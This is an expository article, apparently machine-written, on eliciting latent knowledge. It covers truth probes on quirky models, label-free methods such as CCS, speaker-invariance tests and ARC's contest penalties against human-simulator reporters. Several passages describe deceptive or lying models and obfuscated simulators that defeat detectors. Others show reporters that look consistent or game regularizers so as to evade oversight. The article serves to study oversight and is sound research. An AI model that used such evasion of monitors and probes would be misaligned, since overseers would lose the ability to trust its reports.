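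In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so these labels don't determine which of the two a probe reads. Mallen and colleagues checked by applying the probes to Bob's prompts, where the two differ. The result depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly read the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. To choose a layer without using Bob's examples, the researchers took the earliest one at which a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's.

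Label-free methods did worse. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy examples, and 15% when it used all the examples, including Bob's. The PCA method recovered 54% and 36%, respectively. Adding unlabelled hard questions hurt these methods, even though being able to use such questions was supposed to be their advantage. Varying the phrasing of the prompts also reduced CCS's recovered share on Mistral-7B from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe still recovered 83%.

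Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without reading out the truth. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy examples and flagged examples that departed from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector depends on the network computing something unusual when it stops answering truthfully. A network that always reported B might do nothing unusual on a question that people get wrong.

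### Why the quirky models are a favourable case

A quirky model chooses which rule to use based on the name in the prompt, and a researcher can fit the probe on prompts where the model is truthful. In their limitations section, Mallen and colleagues contrast this with a model that always uses a mechanism that doesn't track truth, but gives false answers only on examples people can't supervise. They did not test such a model. One example would be a model that always answers with what it predicts informed humans would believe.

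Bob's answers are also easier to distinguish from the truth than an informed human's, because he is wrong even on easy questions. Correct labels on easy sums therefore rule out a feature for Bob's answers. Alice is right about everything, including the hard examples, so a probe that tracked what Alice would say would score exactly as well as one that tracked the truth. The experiment shows that probes can still recover correct answers when a model gives wrong ones, but it does not show whether the network represents those answers as true or as what a reliable person would say.

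In one task, Bob makes a mistake that real people make. He assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital, so he would name Chicago as the capital of Illinois. But the models did not learn this rule well. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, too close together for the recovered share to mean much.

Mallen and colleagues add that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the network's natural mechanisms, and that the two characters didn't have to compete for space with much other knowledge. They think it implausible that an ordinary language model keeps a separate representation of what Jennifer Aniston knows active in most contexts. An ordinary network might therefore have fewer belief features than these models, or have them in a form that is harder to read. The measures of difficulty are also rough, and mostly concern what is hard for a model rather than for people.

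### More realistic distractions

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published a broader test of label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labels. They used two open models from 2024, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and had them judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels it uses |
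|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for answering "true" and "false" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Adds examples to the prompt with the model's own earlier answers as labels, over several rounds | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | Look for directions that separate a claim from its negation | None, except to choose which end means "true" |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy |
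| Mixed training | Minimises the CCS loss on the hard task and the labelling error on the easy one together | Easy |
| Consensus ensemble | Adds up many probes, reversing any that disagree with the running total on most examples | None, except to choose which end means "true" |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Adds up many probes, giving more weight to those that do well on the easy task | Easy |

For comparison, the researchers included random probes, prompts with random labels, and both prompts and probes with correct labels for the hard task.

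The first test used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the user said they were unsure and that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing the tense did so by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues infer that the professor's opinion was the most prominent of the three features. They also retested cluster normalization on these problems and found that it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

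Political claims were harder, and only the PCA ensembles avoided classifying them by political leaning when prompted for accuracy. When prompted to identify sexually explicit comments from news sites, only bootstrapped prompting clearly avoided classifying them by toxicity instead. The method that worked on one dataset failed on the other, so a researcher without the correct answers could not have known which to trust.

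A researcher with no labels also can't tell how many of her examples are true. If every claim in the set is correct, every version ending in "true" is true and every version ending in "false" is false, so normalisation removes truth along with the appended word. CCS and PCA did become much worse when all the solutions in the training set were correct, but surprisingly they did as well or better when all were incorrect.

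The researchers also tested whether probes could detect malicious computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one. No other probe exceeded 0.75 on either model. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the balance of safe and malicious commands could not affect it.

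### Confidence about questions with no answer

Canavan and colleagues then mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgments, edited so that none was objectively right or wrong. A good method should give the mathematics solutions high or low scores and the judgments intermediate ones. They measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores.

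If the mathematics scores have a variance of 1, the political scores have a variance of 0.1, and both have the same average, the mathematics scores' share of the combined variance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the two variances are equal, the share is 50%. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated mathematics questions from political ones by giving them different scores. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in their summary of the work that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. We would expect this pattern from a feature for what certain people endorse, but it would also arise if the model treated value judgments like factual claims and its early guesses happened to favor one side. The experiment can't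 distinguish these explanations.

### What easy labels add to label-free search

The ensembles and mixed training resemble Burns's plan to list the prominent features and then use a little more information to pick out truth. The PCA ensembles succeeded with political claims, and some combinations did better than the other approaches on the mathematics problems, but none did well on every test.

The easy-weighted ensemble divides each probe's AUROC on the easy task by 0.1 and raises e to the result to get the probe's weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of one with 0.6. This suppresses probes for features like tense, which don't help decide which of two numbers is larger. But informed people can compare numbers, so probes for T and B would both have an AUROC near 1 and receive nearly equal weights. Where the two disagreed, the ensemble's answer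 would match whichever probe had the larger scores. Mixed training has the same limit, since both probes would have a low loss on easy and hard questions.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning methods or more elaborate consistency checks, and they describe the mixture of mathematics and politics as unrealistic. Other methods may do better on their datasets, but that would still not show that those methods could separate truth from informed belief.

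### Why a probe for B would pass these tests

To score a probe, an experimenter needs the right answers. Apart from the value judgments, which had no right answers, every question in these studies therefore had an answer that somebody knew. A probe for what that person believed would have matched the answer key as well as a truth probe on the reviews, the sums, the political claims and the malicious commands.

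Labels can exclude the rivals that the researchers did test, such as "Banana" and the professor's answer. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, probes trained with labels scored 94% on the reviews with random words and 85% on those with Alice's opinion, while ordinary CCS did little better than guessing on either. The activations therefore contained the right answer, and a probe could find it when given labels.

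Results on these rivals therefore don't show whether a probe would find T or B. Label-free methods might find T if it were more prominent than B, but none of the experiments measured how prominent an informed human's beliefs are. Supervised probes might also favour T, as the middle-layer probes favoured the correct answer over the model's output, but B is not an output and could be present in the middle layers too. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no one can check the answers, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it has serious consequences.

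## Can changing the speaker tell them apart?

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, label-free probes picked up Alice's opinion of a film review instead of the review's actual sentiment. A researcher could catch this mistake without labels by replacing Alice with someone who has different opinions. A feature that tracks the speaker's belief would change, but a truth feature would not, because the review is still the same.

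Changing the speaker rules out features that track the speaker's beliefs. It doesn't rule out B, because what well-informed people believe today, like the truth, doesn't depend on who is speaking. The test can also reject a real truth feature, because the speaker's identity is sometimes evidence about whether a statement is true, and the model's estimate should then change with the speaker.

### The speaker-invariance test

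Let f(x, s) be the value that a candidate f gives to statement x when the prompt presents s as the speaker. The researcher records f for several statements and speakers and computes

V(f) = (variance across speakers, averaged over statements) / (total variance over all pairs).

A candidate is speaker-invariant if V(f) = 0. Dividing by the total variance keeps a candidate from passing merely because it uses a small scale.

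The table below is an invented example, and its three middle columns show what each speaker would believe. The astrobiologist is convinced there is life on Mars, though most of her colleagues doubt it. As before, we assume the model has inferred that the microbes exist.

| Statement | Physician in 1850 | Flat-earther today | Astrobiologist today | T, any speaker | B, any speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
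| Cats are mammals. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The Earth is round. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bad air causes cholera. | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Microbes live beneath the surface of Mars. | no | no | yes | yes | no |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a feature for the speaker's belief has no variance on the cat statement, because the speakers agree about it. On each of the other three statements, one speaker disagrees with the other two, so the variance is 2/9. The average over all four statements is therefore 1/6. Seven of the twelve values are 1, so the total variance is 7/12 × 5/12 = 35/144. Dividing the average by the total gives V = 24/35, or about 0.69. For T and B, V is 0.

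The researcher only needs speakers who disagree. She doesn't need to know whether there are microbes on Mars, so the test works on questions outside L, where she has no trusted labels.

It is safer for the prompt to describe the speaker and have someone ask him about the statement than to have him assert it. If a flat-earther sincerely asserts that the Earth is round, the model may infer that he believes it, and the speaker's belief would then be "yes" in every cell. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) has a useful template with separate fields for the speaker's identity and the claim, so a researcher can change the speaker without changing the claim. Its controls also vary whether the speaker's claim comes before or after the question.

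The replies being compared should also have identical wording. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explores probes based on the characters a model can play. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built such directions from the difference between honest and deceptive characters. They tested them on replies such as "I do not know the answer", which is a lie only if the model knows the answer. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main directions did no better than random ones on two of four models. The directions had mostly tracked how the characters phrased their replies.

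Even an irrelevant change to the prompt can change a readout. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that contexts irrelevant to a sentence's truth still had a sizeable effect on its position along the directions that probes found. A real truth probe will therefore rarely have a V of exactly zero. The researcher should compare a probe's V with the variation from a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the speaker.

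### Beliefs that do not depend on the speaker

B passes the test because its information index refers to a particular group of people that doesn't include the current speaker. Changing the setting can rule out some belief features of this kind. If the prompt places the conversation in London in 1850, a feature for what well-informed people in the setting believe will mark "Bad air causes cholera" as true. T will still mark it as false, and so will a feature for what well-informed people believe today.

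| Candidate | Change only the speaker | Change the setting to 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker believes | changes | changes |
| What informed people in the setting believe | stays | changes |
| What informed people believe today | stays | stays |
| T | stays | stays |

Making the speaker a physician, as in the earlier example, also changes the setting. A researcher who wants to know which belief feature she has removed should therefore change the speaker and the setting separately.

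A text predictor could use both kinds of belief feature. Predicting old texts requires the opinions of their own time, but most of its training text is recent, and a feature fixed on present-day opinion would be enough for that. A chatbot's training may add another fixed point of view, that of the assistant it usually plays. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as whatever this assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question to establish this belief, then test whether probes still recover it when the model plays a character who contradicts the facts. A probe that succeeds does not simply follow the character. But the researchers discard questions that the assistant gets wrong, so on the remaining ones its stated view, the accepted answer and the model's best estimate all agree.

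A researcher might try to move the fixed feature by telling the model that today's experts have changed their minds. If a prompt reports that most biologists now deny that cats are mammals, B should follow the biologists and T should not move. But a model that knows any biology would probably not believe the report, and then neither feature would move. The report would be more credible on a hard question, but expert opinion is good evidence there, so T should move as well.

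### When a truth feature should move

Some statements are true for one speaker and false for another. "I was born in England" is true if Darwin says it and false if Marie Curie does. A researcher can leave such statements out.

Fiction is harder to exclude, because the model may treat a prompt about an unusual speaker as the start of a story. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to five kinds of truth, including fictional truths such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes fitted to any of the five kinds worked well on the others. A probe for ordinary facts can therefore also respond to what is true within a story. It might mark "Bad air causes cholera" as true in a story where bad air causes cholera.

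The speaker's word can also be evidence. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.5, that probability should rise to 0.9 when someone who is right 90% of the time asserts it, and fall to 0.2 when the speaker is right only 20% of the time. Even a good truth feature would therefore fail the speaker test on this statement. If the model starts at 0.999, the same two speakers move the probability only to about 0.9999 and 0.996. The test is therefore most reliable where the model is already nearly certain, but people can label many of those statements without it.

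Models differ in how much they respond to a speaker's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a source with a stated accuracy suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A Gemma model followed the suggestion 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. A Qwen model followed it about 27% of the time regardless of the stated accuracy.

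These figures concern answers, which a model might change just to please someone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests that explanation by varying who will read the reply. A user's false belief shifted the answers towards it about as much when only a private grader would see them as when the user would. That fits with models treating the user's claim partly as evidence. Activations can shift too. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer in a dialogue, freezes it, and tracks its output after the user speaks again. The output moved with the answer the model ended up keeping.

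### Playing Darwin

The study closest to a speaker test is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, from June 2026. Its researchers had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. The character would probably have accepted the *era-believed* statements, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and would have rejected the *era-false* statements.

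Era-believed and era-false statements are both false, so a truth feature should treat them alike whichever character the model plays. A feature for the character's beliefs should mark the era-believed statements true and the era-false ones false.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to 800 true and 800 false factual statements, with no character in the prompt. The probe gave era-believed statements an average score of −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements that the character would also have accepted. They then induced the characters in several ways. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The gap is the change in the average era-believed score minus the change in the average era-false score.

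| Method | What the researchers did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Put 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, without naming the character | +0.46 |
| System prompt | Described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge | +0.86 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained the model on 300 answers in character | +0.93 |
| Open Character Training | Trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook, then on self-descriptions in character | +0.56 |

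The gap was positive for every character under the first three methods and for 14 of the 15 under the last, so the probe did respond to who was speaking. But the positive gaps don't mean the model came to represent the characters' errors as true. At another layer, for instance, a system prompt lowered the scores of both kinds of statement, by 0.91 for era-believed ones and 1.88 for era-false ones.

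The researchers also measured the size of the effect on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. After supervised fine-tuning, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 and era-true ones 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the era-believed average by only 0.05. The model had adopted the role, since it identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but it defended only 14.2% of the era-believed claims when the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree".

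Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Those models defended 62.3% of the claims, and a probe refitted to their activations showed a gap of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model's behaviour harmful in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. This training raised scores by 0.28 for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, although nobody had asked the models to play a character.

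The original probe was not just tracking the character's beliefs, although the network did contain the information needed to do that. The study's separate probe for an era's beliefs distinguished statements that people of the era believed from those they considered false with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction is nearly at right angles to the truth probe's.

The result fits a probe for B equally well. Well-informed people today know that there is no luminiferous aether, so a feature that tracks their beliefs would also have stayed low while the model played Darwin.

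The researchers also warn that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. A sentence about the aether is more likely in a Victorian's writing than an error Victorians had already rejected, so a feature that tracks likelihood could also produce a positive gap.

Their controls give some support to this worry. At the earlier layer in Llama, 32 facts from a character's own life produced a gap of 0.88. Facts from the lives of other characters, who also lived in the past and shared some of the same errors, produced 0.67. Encyclopedia-style facts about things like Antarctica involved no historical character but still produced 0.33, more than a third of the 0.88 gap. In Qwen 3 8B, only facts from the character's own life produced a positive gap.

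### Conversations that reverse the readout

Other truth probes' scores have depended much more on the speaker. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B that scored right answers to yes/no questions higher than wrong ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question falsely. After a few exchanges, the probe scored wrong answers to basic science questions higher than right ones.

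Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which answer was expected. They refitted it on examples that included opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the right answer whether or not that answer was expected. The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, wrong answers scored higher than right ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as each side spoke.

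Explicit fiction had much less effect. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about it barely moved. The model's own part in the conversation seems to have mattered more than the content. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs.

Some of these questions are poorly suited to a speaker test. The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" is, and people dispute the answer for a language model. The questions about chakras are less ambiguous, and the reversal there suggests that the probe partly tracked the position of the character the model was playing. It is unclear why role-play affected this probe so much and the June study's probe so little, but the studies used different models, probes and prompts. Lampinen and colleagues also found slightly weaker reversals in the 12-billion-parameter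 Gemma model and little change in the 4-billion-parameter one.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares truth probes across eight models while the models play liberal or conservative characters. On controversial statements, the probes' outputs differed between the characters, and only one significant difference was in the unexpected direction. Such statements often have no agreed answer, so neither T nor B has a clear value for them.

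Ying and colleagues tested an extreme speaker with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled true statements in this role as lies, because the user expects falsehoods. Probes fitted to ordinary statements did little better than guessing on this dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, including this one. A direction that fits these labels has to rank false statements above true ones for the dishonest speaker and do the reverse elsewhere, so it would fail the speaker test.

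### Frozen and refitted probes

A prompt can also affect truth probes without mentioning any speaker. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted some probes to bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and others to the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes were almost at right angles, but probes fitted under differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another. A researcher who compares a speaker's answer to a question with a bare statement might therefore mistake the effect of the question for an effect of the speaker.

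Two probes at right angles can still classify statements in nearly the same way. Ying and colleagues worked with activations of 8,192 numbers that varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions and still give nearly the same outputs. Ordinary cosine similarity between probes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%.

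For the speaker test, it makes sense to fit one probe and apply it unchanged to every speaker. If the researcher fits a new probe for each speaker, a difference may only mean that she has found another direction that fits the labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting a frozen probe's scores alongside those of refitted probes before concluding that a representation has changed.

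A frozen probe can also give misleading results if training has changed the model. After Open Character Training, the gap between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.20 with the refitted probe but only 0.04 with the frozen one. When the researchers kept the frozen probe's direction but reset its scale using the trained model's average scores for true and false statements, the gap rose to 0.39, so most of the shortfall had come from the scale.

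Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a frozen probe to test whether the model itself had changed. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and other documents about people who use AI assistants. One copy read that users mostly want to help others, another that they mostly want to exploit others, a third that they pursue legitimate personal goals, and a fourth that they simply want to finish a task. In each copy, a truth probe fitted to the original model rated the view of users that the copy was trained on as more true than the other three. The result held when the researchers negated the claims.

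The probe was applied to bare statements, with no speaker to imitate, so role-play in the prompt doesn't explain the shift. But the training documents presented their claims as established findings or background facts. Training on them could change the model's estimate of what is true, its estimate of what informed people believe, or both. The frozen probe's output would shift the same way in each case if the probe read the feature that changed.

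## Can unlabeled properties tell them apart?

Changing the speaker can rule out a feature for the speaker's own beliefs, but it does not distinguish T from B. A researcher could instead look for another property that T has and B lacks. Burns proposed that this property could be confidence on questions that no human can answer. Paul Christiano argued that the truth should be simpler to read out than an imitation of it. ARC and the entrants to its contest devised training penalties against the human simulator. None of these ideas is certain to work. Burns's test is the most promising for a researcher who already has two probes, if she can find the right questions.

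### Confidence where people have no opinion

GPT-n, the superhuman text predictor that Burns imagined, would encode facts that nobody knows. On questions about those facts, B should stay near 0.5, because people would have no idea of the answers, while T should be close to 0 or 1. The researcher can test for this difference without knowing the answers, as long as she knows that people don't have them.

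Suppose she applies her two probes to four statements on which nobody has an opinion. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| This newly designed protein binds zinc. | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Adding this compound makes the alloy more brittle. | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Somebody made up the figures in this table. | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| This new conjecture fails for some number below a trillion. | 0.05 | 0.49 |

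R1's values are on average 0.455 away from one half, while R2's are only about 0.03 away. If T and B are the only candidates, R1 reads T. She can then use R1 on questions where people are confident but possibly wrong, as long as R1 still reads T there.

A critic of Burns's plan objected that a model of human belief could be very confident where it departs from the truth, because people who think they have seen all the relevant evidence don't hedge. After a skilful theft from the SmartVault, B might give "The diamond is safe" a probability of 0.99 and T might give it 0.01, which are equally far from 0.5. Burns answered that the researcher chooses the questions, so she can pick ones on which people have no real opinion. The critic accepted that this might work. Burns's reply seems right, because the test doesn't have to use the questions that the researcher most wants answered.

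Suitable questions must leave people unsure even after they have done their best, and the model must represent the correct answers. The middle digit of the product of two large numbers fails the first requirement. Nobody has an opinion about it offhand, but anyone could work it out. Since B describes what people would believe given enough time to use their information, it could also assign high probability to the correct digit. If the researcher is worried about a feature for the beliefs of AI-assisted experts, she needs questions that would leave those experts unsure too.

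Another kind of belief feature could pass the test even on well-chosen questions. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest suggested hiding part of the reporter's input, so that a human simulator would be unsure what the person had seen. ARC replied that the simulator could assume the person was confident and make its best guess, since only confident answers become training labels.

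Suppose the model expects that 4.9% of people would confidently say "yes" to a question, 0.1% would confidently say "no", and 95% would have no opinion. If we count no opinion as one half, ordinary B has a value of 0.049 + 0.95/2 = 0.524. A feature for what people would say *if they were confident* has a value of 0.049/0.05 = 0.98, which looks as close to certainty as T's value.

A language model could plausibly represent this second quantity, because people mostly write about matters on which they have an opinion. The mistake would often be harmless, since people usually become confident about a hard question by finding the answer. But if somebody has arranged the evidence to mislead people, those who become confident will usually have been fooled, and the feature would then track the deception.

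The probe may also hide the uncertainty that the test relies on. CCS rewards values near 0 and 1. Canavan and colleagues tried several methods that don't use correct labels for the task, and none reliably gave lower confidence to questions with no right answer. The researcher would do better to fit her probes with a method that doesn't reward confidence itself.

Burns also considered another candidate feature, what a misaligned AI system would say, which would be as confident as T. Such a system would know the truth and sometimes lie. A researcher who has both features but doesn't know which is which can still list the questions on which they disagree, which are the ones the system lies about. Burns suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the activations behind its answers should predict the disagreements better than those behind the honest answers. Burns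 called this a very rough sketch. It wouldn't help distinguish T from B, because people who are honestly mistaken don't know which of their answers are wrong.

All this assumes that the model isn't deceptive. Burns set deception aside, though his critic worried that a deceptive model might produce only the activations that go with human beliefs once it was in use. Nobody seems to have run the confidence test on a model that has information people lack. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed experiments on models with hidden knowledge among the work they hoped for.

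### Is the truth simpler to read?

In a comment on Burns's plan, Christiano argued that everything depends on how simply the model represents the truth. A linear probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights and perhaps one constant, far fewer parameters than a reporter needs to work out what a person would conclude about cameras, robbers and diamonds. If the truth lies along a direction, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating that ARC had described, so a training method biased toward simple solutions should produce an honest reporter.

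Christiano added that label-free methods and ordinary training on labels rely on much the same assumption, that the truth is simple enough to read out, so he saw less difference between them than Burns did. He wanted to use every available label, but thought a method that needed the labels to perform well was probably overfitting.

Christiano treated the simplicity of truth as an empirical bet. He had no clear picture of why claims in ordinary language should have a very simple representation in a model that understands things humans don't. He still thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than using the same knowledge to minimise the training loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his own hypothesis about GPT-n at 75 to 80% and guessed that Christiano was at about 60%.

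Even if Christiano wins the bet, B may be just as simple. If the language model already has a direction that represents what people believe, a probe for B also has 4,096 weights.

Other measures of simplicity might break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of T. Weight decay, a common choice, penalises large weights, and a probe can use smaller weights on whichever feature moves the activations further, which may be B.

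Experiments give the bet some support for models that know no more than people do. Linear probes could read the right answer from the quirky models' activations even when "Bob" was in the prompt and the models answered wrongly. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. It describes the main difficulty of ELK as finding patterns that still hold on questions whose answers nobody can verify.

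Harris and colleagues also cite OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors, where training the strong student on task-related material without labels before it saw the supervisor's labels reliably helped it recover the right answers. Harris and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can avoid learning a supervisor's errors when the intended concept is already prominent enough to seem the simpler explanation. The same mechanism would favour B in a model where informed belief was the more prominent concept.

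### Penalties on how the reporter works

ARC tried to make such preferences explicit. A regularizer is a penalty that training adds to the ordinary error:

total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator make no errors on trusted labels, so training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues examined five penalties that they hoped would be larger for the simulator.

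Two obvious properties to compare are complexity and computation time. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, whereas the direct translator only needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size. Suppose the simulator takes a million parameters, and the translator takes 200,000 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's physics and ours. The translator is smaller if there are three layers, such as rigid bodies, molecules and atoms, but larger if there are more than five.

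Favoring reporters that use less computation time gives the translator a better chance, because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator must redo the reasoning in human terms. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for a person to reason through. Very hard puzzles may not restore it, because both reporters could fail on them.

Their third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it computes them one after another, using one unit of computation per step. A robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera at step 10 and takes the diamond at step 20. The picture tears at step 90, and the video ends at step 100. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" after step 20. The human simulator's answer depends on whether a viewer will notice anything, so it needs the rest of the video. If training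 penalizes each reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, the penalty is about 20 for the translator and about 100 for the simulator. Training also has to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all its work without penalty.

The counterexample involves a more careful robber. At step 10 he tampers with the camera so well that no clue will ever appear, and he will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Viewers are then certain to think the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether he will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it found proof that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is. People's beliefs are correct in training, so this shortcut never contradicts a label. If it ever saves a few steps in training, the penalty favours it over honest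 translation.

ARC compares this penalty to attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the early ones. Mallen and colleagues used a similar rule to choose a layer in the quirky models. The careful robber example suggests that this preference could go wrong for B. A network might recall in an early layer what experts say about a claim and finish its own assessment several layers later, so the preference could select expert opinion.

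Another proposal penalised reporters that work with many different predictors. A dictionary for one predictor would produce nonsense with another, while a human simulator would work with any predictor because it only needs the predicted video. But a simulator could check whether it was attached to the right predictor and answer nonsensically if it wasn't. It would need to store little information for this check if a short description of the predictor is enough, as it is for a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

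### Catching inconsistent answers

The last of ARC's penalties compares answers across situations. Two thefts might have nearly identical actions and footage, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but a person who sees both might notice that something is wrong.

One contest entry turned this into a test of continuity. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it move. The direct translator outputs "gone" all ten times, while the simulator switches to "safe" on the tenth. Training could penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activations have barely changed.

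However, a small change in activations can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores information as something like sentences, inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answer then has to change abruptly too, and may do so more often than the simulator's. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

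More general checks have a better chance, because a dishonest reporter wouldn't know which situations people were going to compare. Keeping a false story consistent across all of them might take more work than telling the truth. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could always learn to look consistent. They doubted that consistency alone could determine the truth without a preference for simple hypotheses, as it would if no false story could pass the checks. The work of looking consistent also depends mostly on how people reason, so it needn't increase as the predictor grows. They called this argument very far from watertight.

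Logical consistency can help find correct labels, but it does not guarantee them. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. They used a task on which language models far outperform people. Five annotators produced labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test questions. The label-free method was 80% correct, the same as training on correct labels.

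The search therefore did not settle on the answers these annotators would have given, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of label-free methods. But the annotators' labels show that perfectly consistent answers can often be wrong. The method failed when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. The method finds concepts already prominent in the model, which may include experts' informed beliefs.

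### The obfuscated simulator and "mind-blindness"

ARC's contest drew many variations on these ideas. ARC paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample ARC had listed so far, even if ARC then found a new one.

A natural idea was to look for the model of a person inside the reporter. A contestant who received an honorable mention called his version "mind-blindness". It trains three networks:

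1. A human simulator, built on purpose, learns to predict how people will answer questions and explain their answers.
2. A detector learns to predict this simulator's activations from the reporter's activations.
3. The reporter learns to answer the labelled questions correctly while making the detector fail.

The contestant argued that a reporter could easily disguise its answers, but that simulating a person without leaving any trace in its activations would be harder.

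The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s counterexample to this family of proposals is an *obfuscated* human simulator. It still computes what people would believe, but it scrambles the intermediate steps so that no other network can use them. Many cryptographers think it plausible that almost any program can be scrambled this way, and much weaker scrambling would defeat the proposals ARC received. If the direct translator is complicated enough, the obfuscated simulator is still simpler, so training would favor it.

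This counterexample matters less for a researcher with two finished probes. A linear probe is a list of weights, so it can't scramble anything. The belief feature it reads formed while the network was learning to predict text, and that training didn't reward the network for disguising it. She could therefore check which of R1 and R2 is more useful to a network that predicts human behaviour. According to ARC, such a check needs data other than confident answers, such as what people say when they are uncertain or how uncertain they think they are. The check would become unreliable if she then trained the network until it passed.

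### Rewarding a useful reporter

Other entries rewarded a property that only an honest reporter was supposed to have. If two situations produce the same footage but the diamond is missing in one, the human simulator gives the same answers in both, so training could reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

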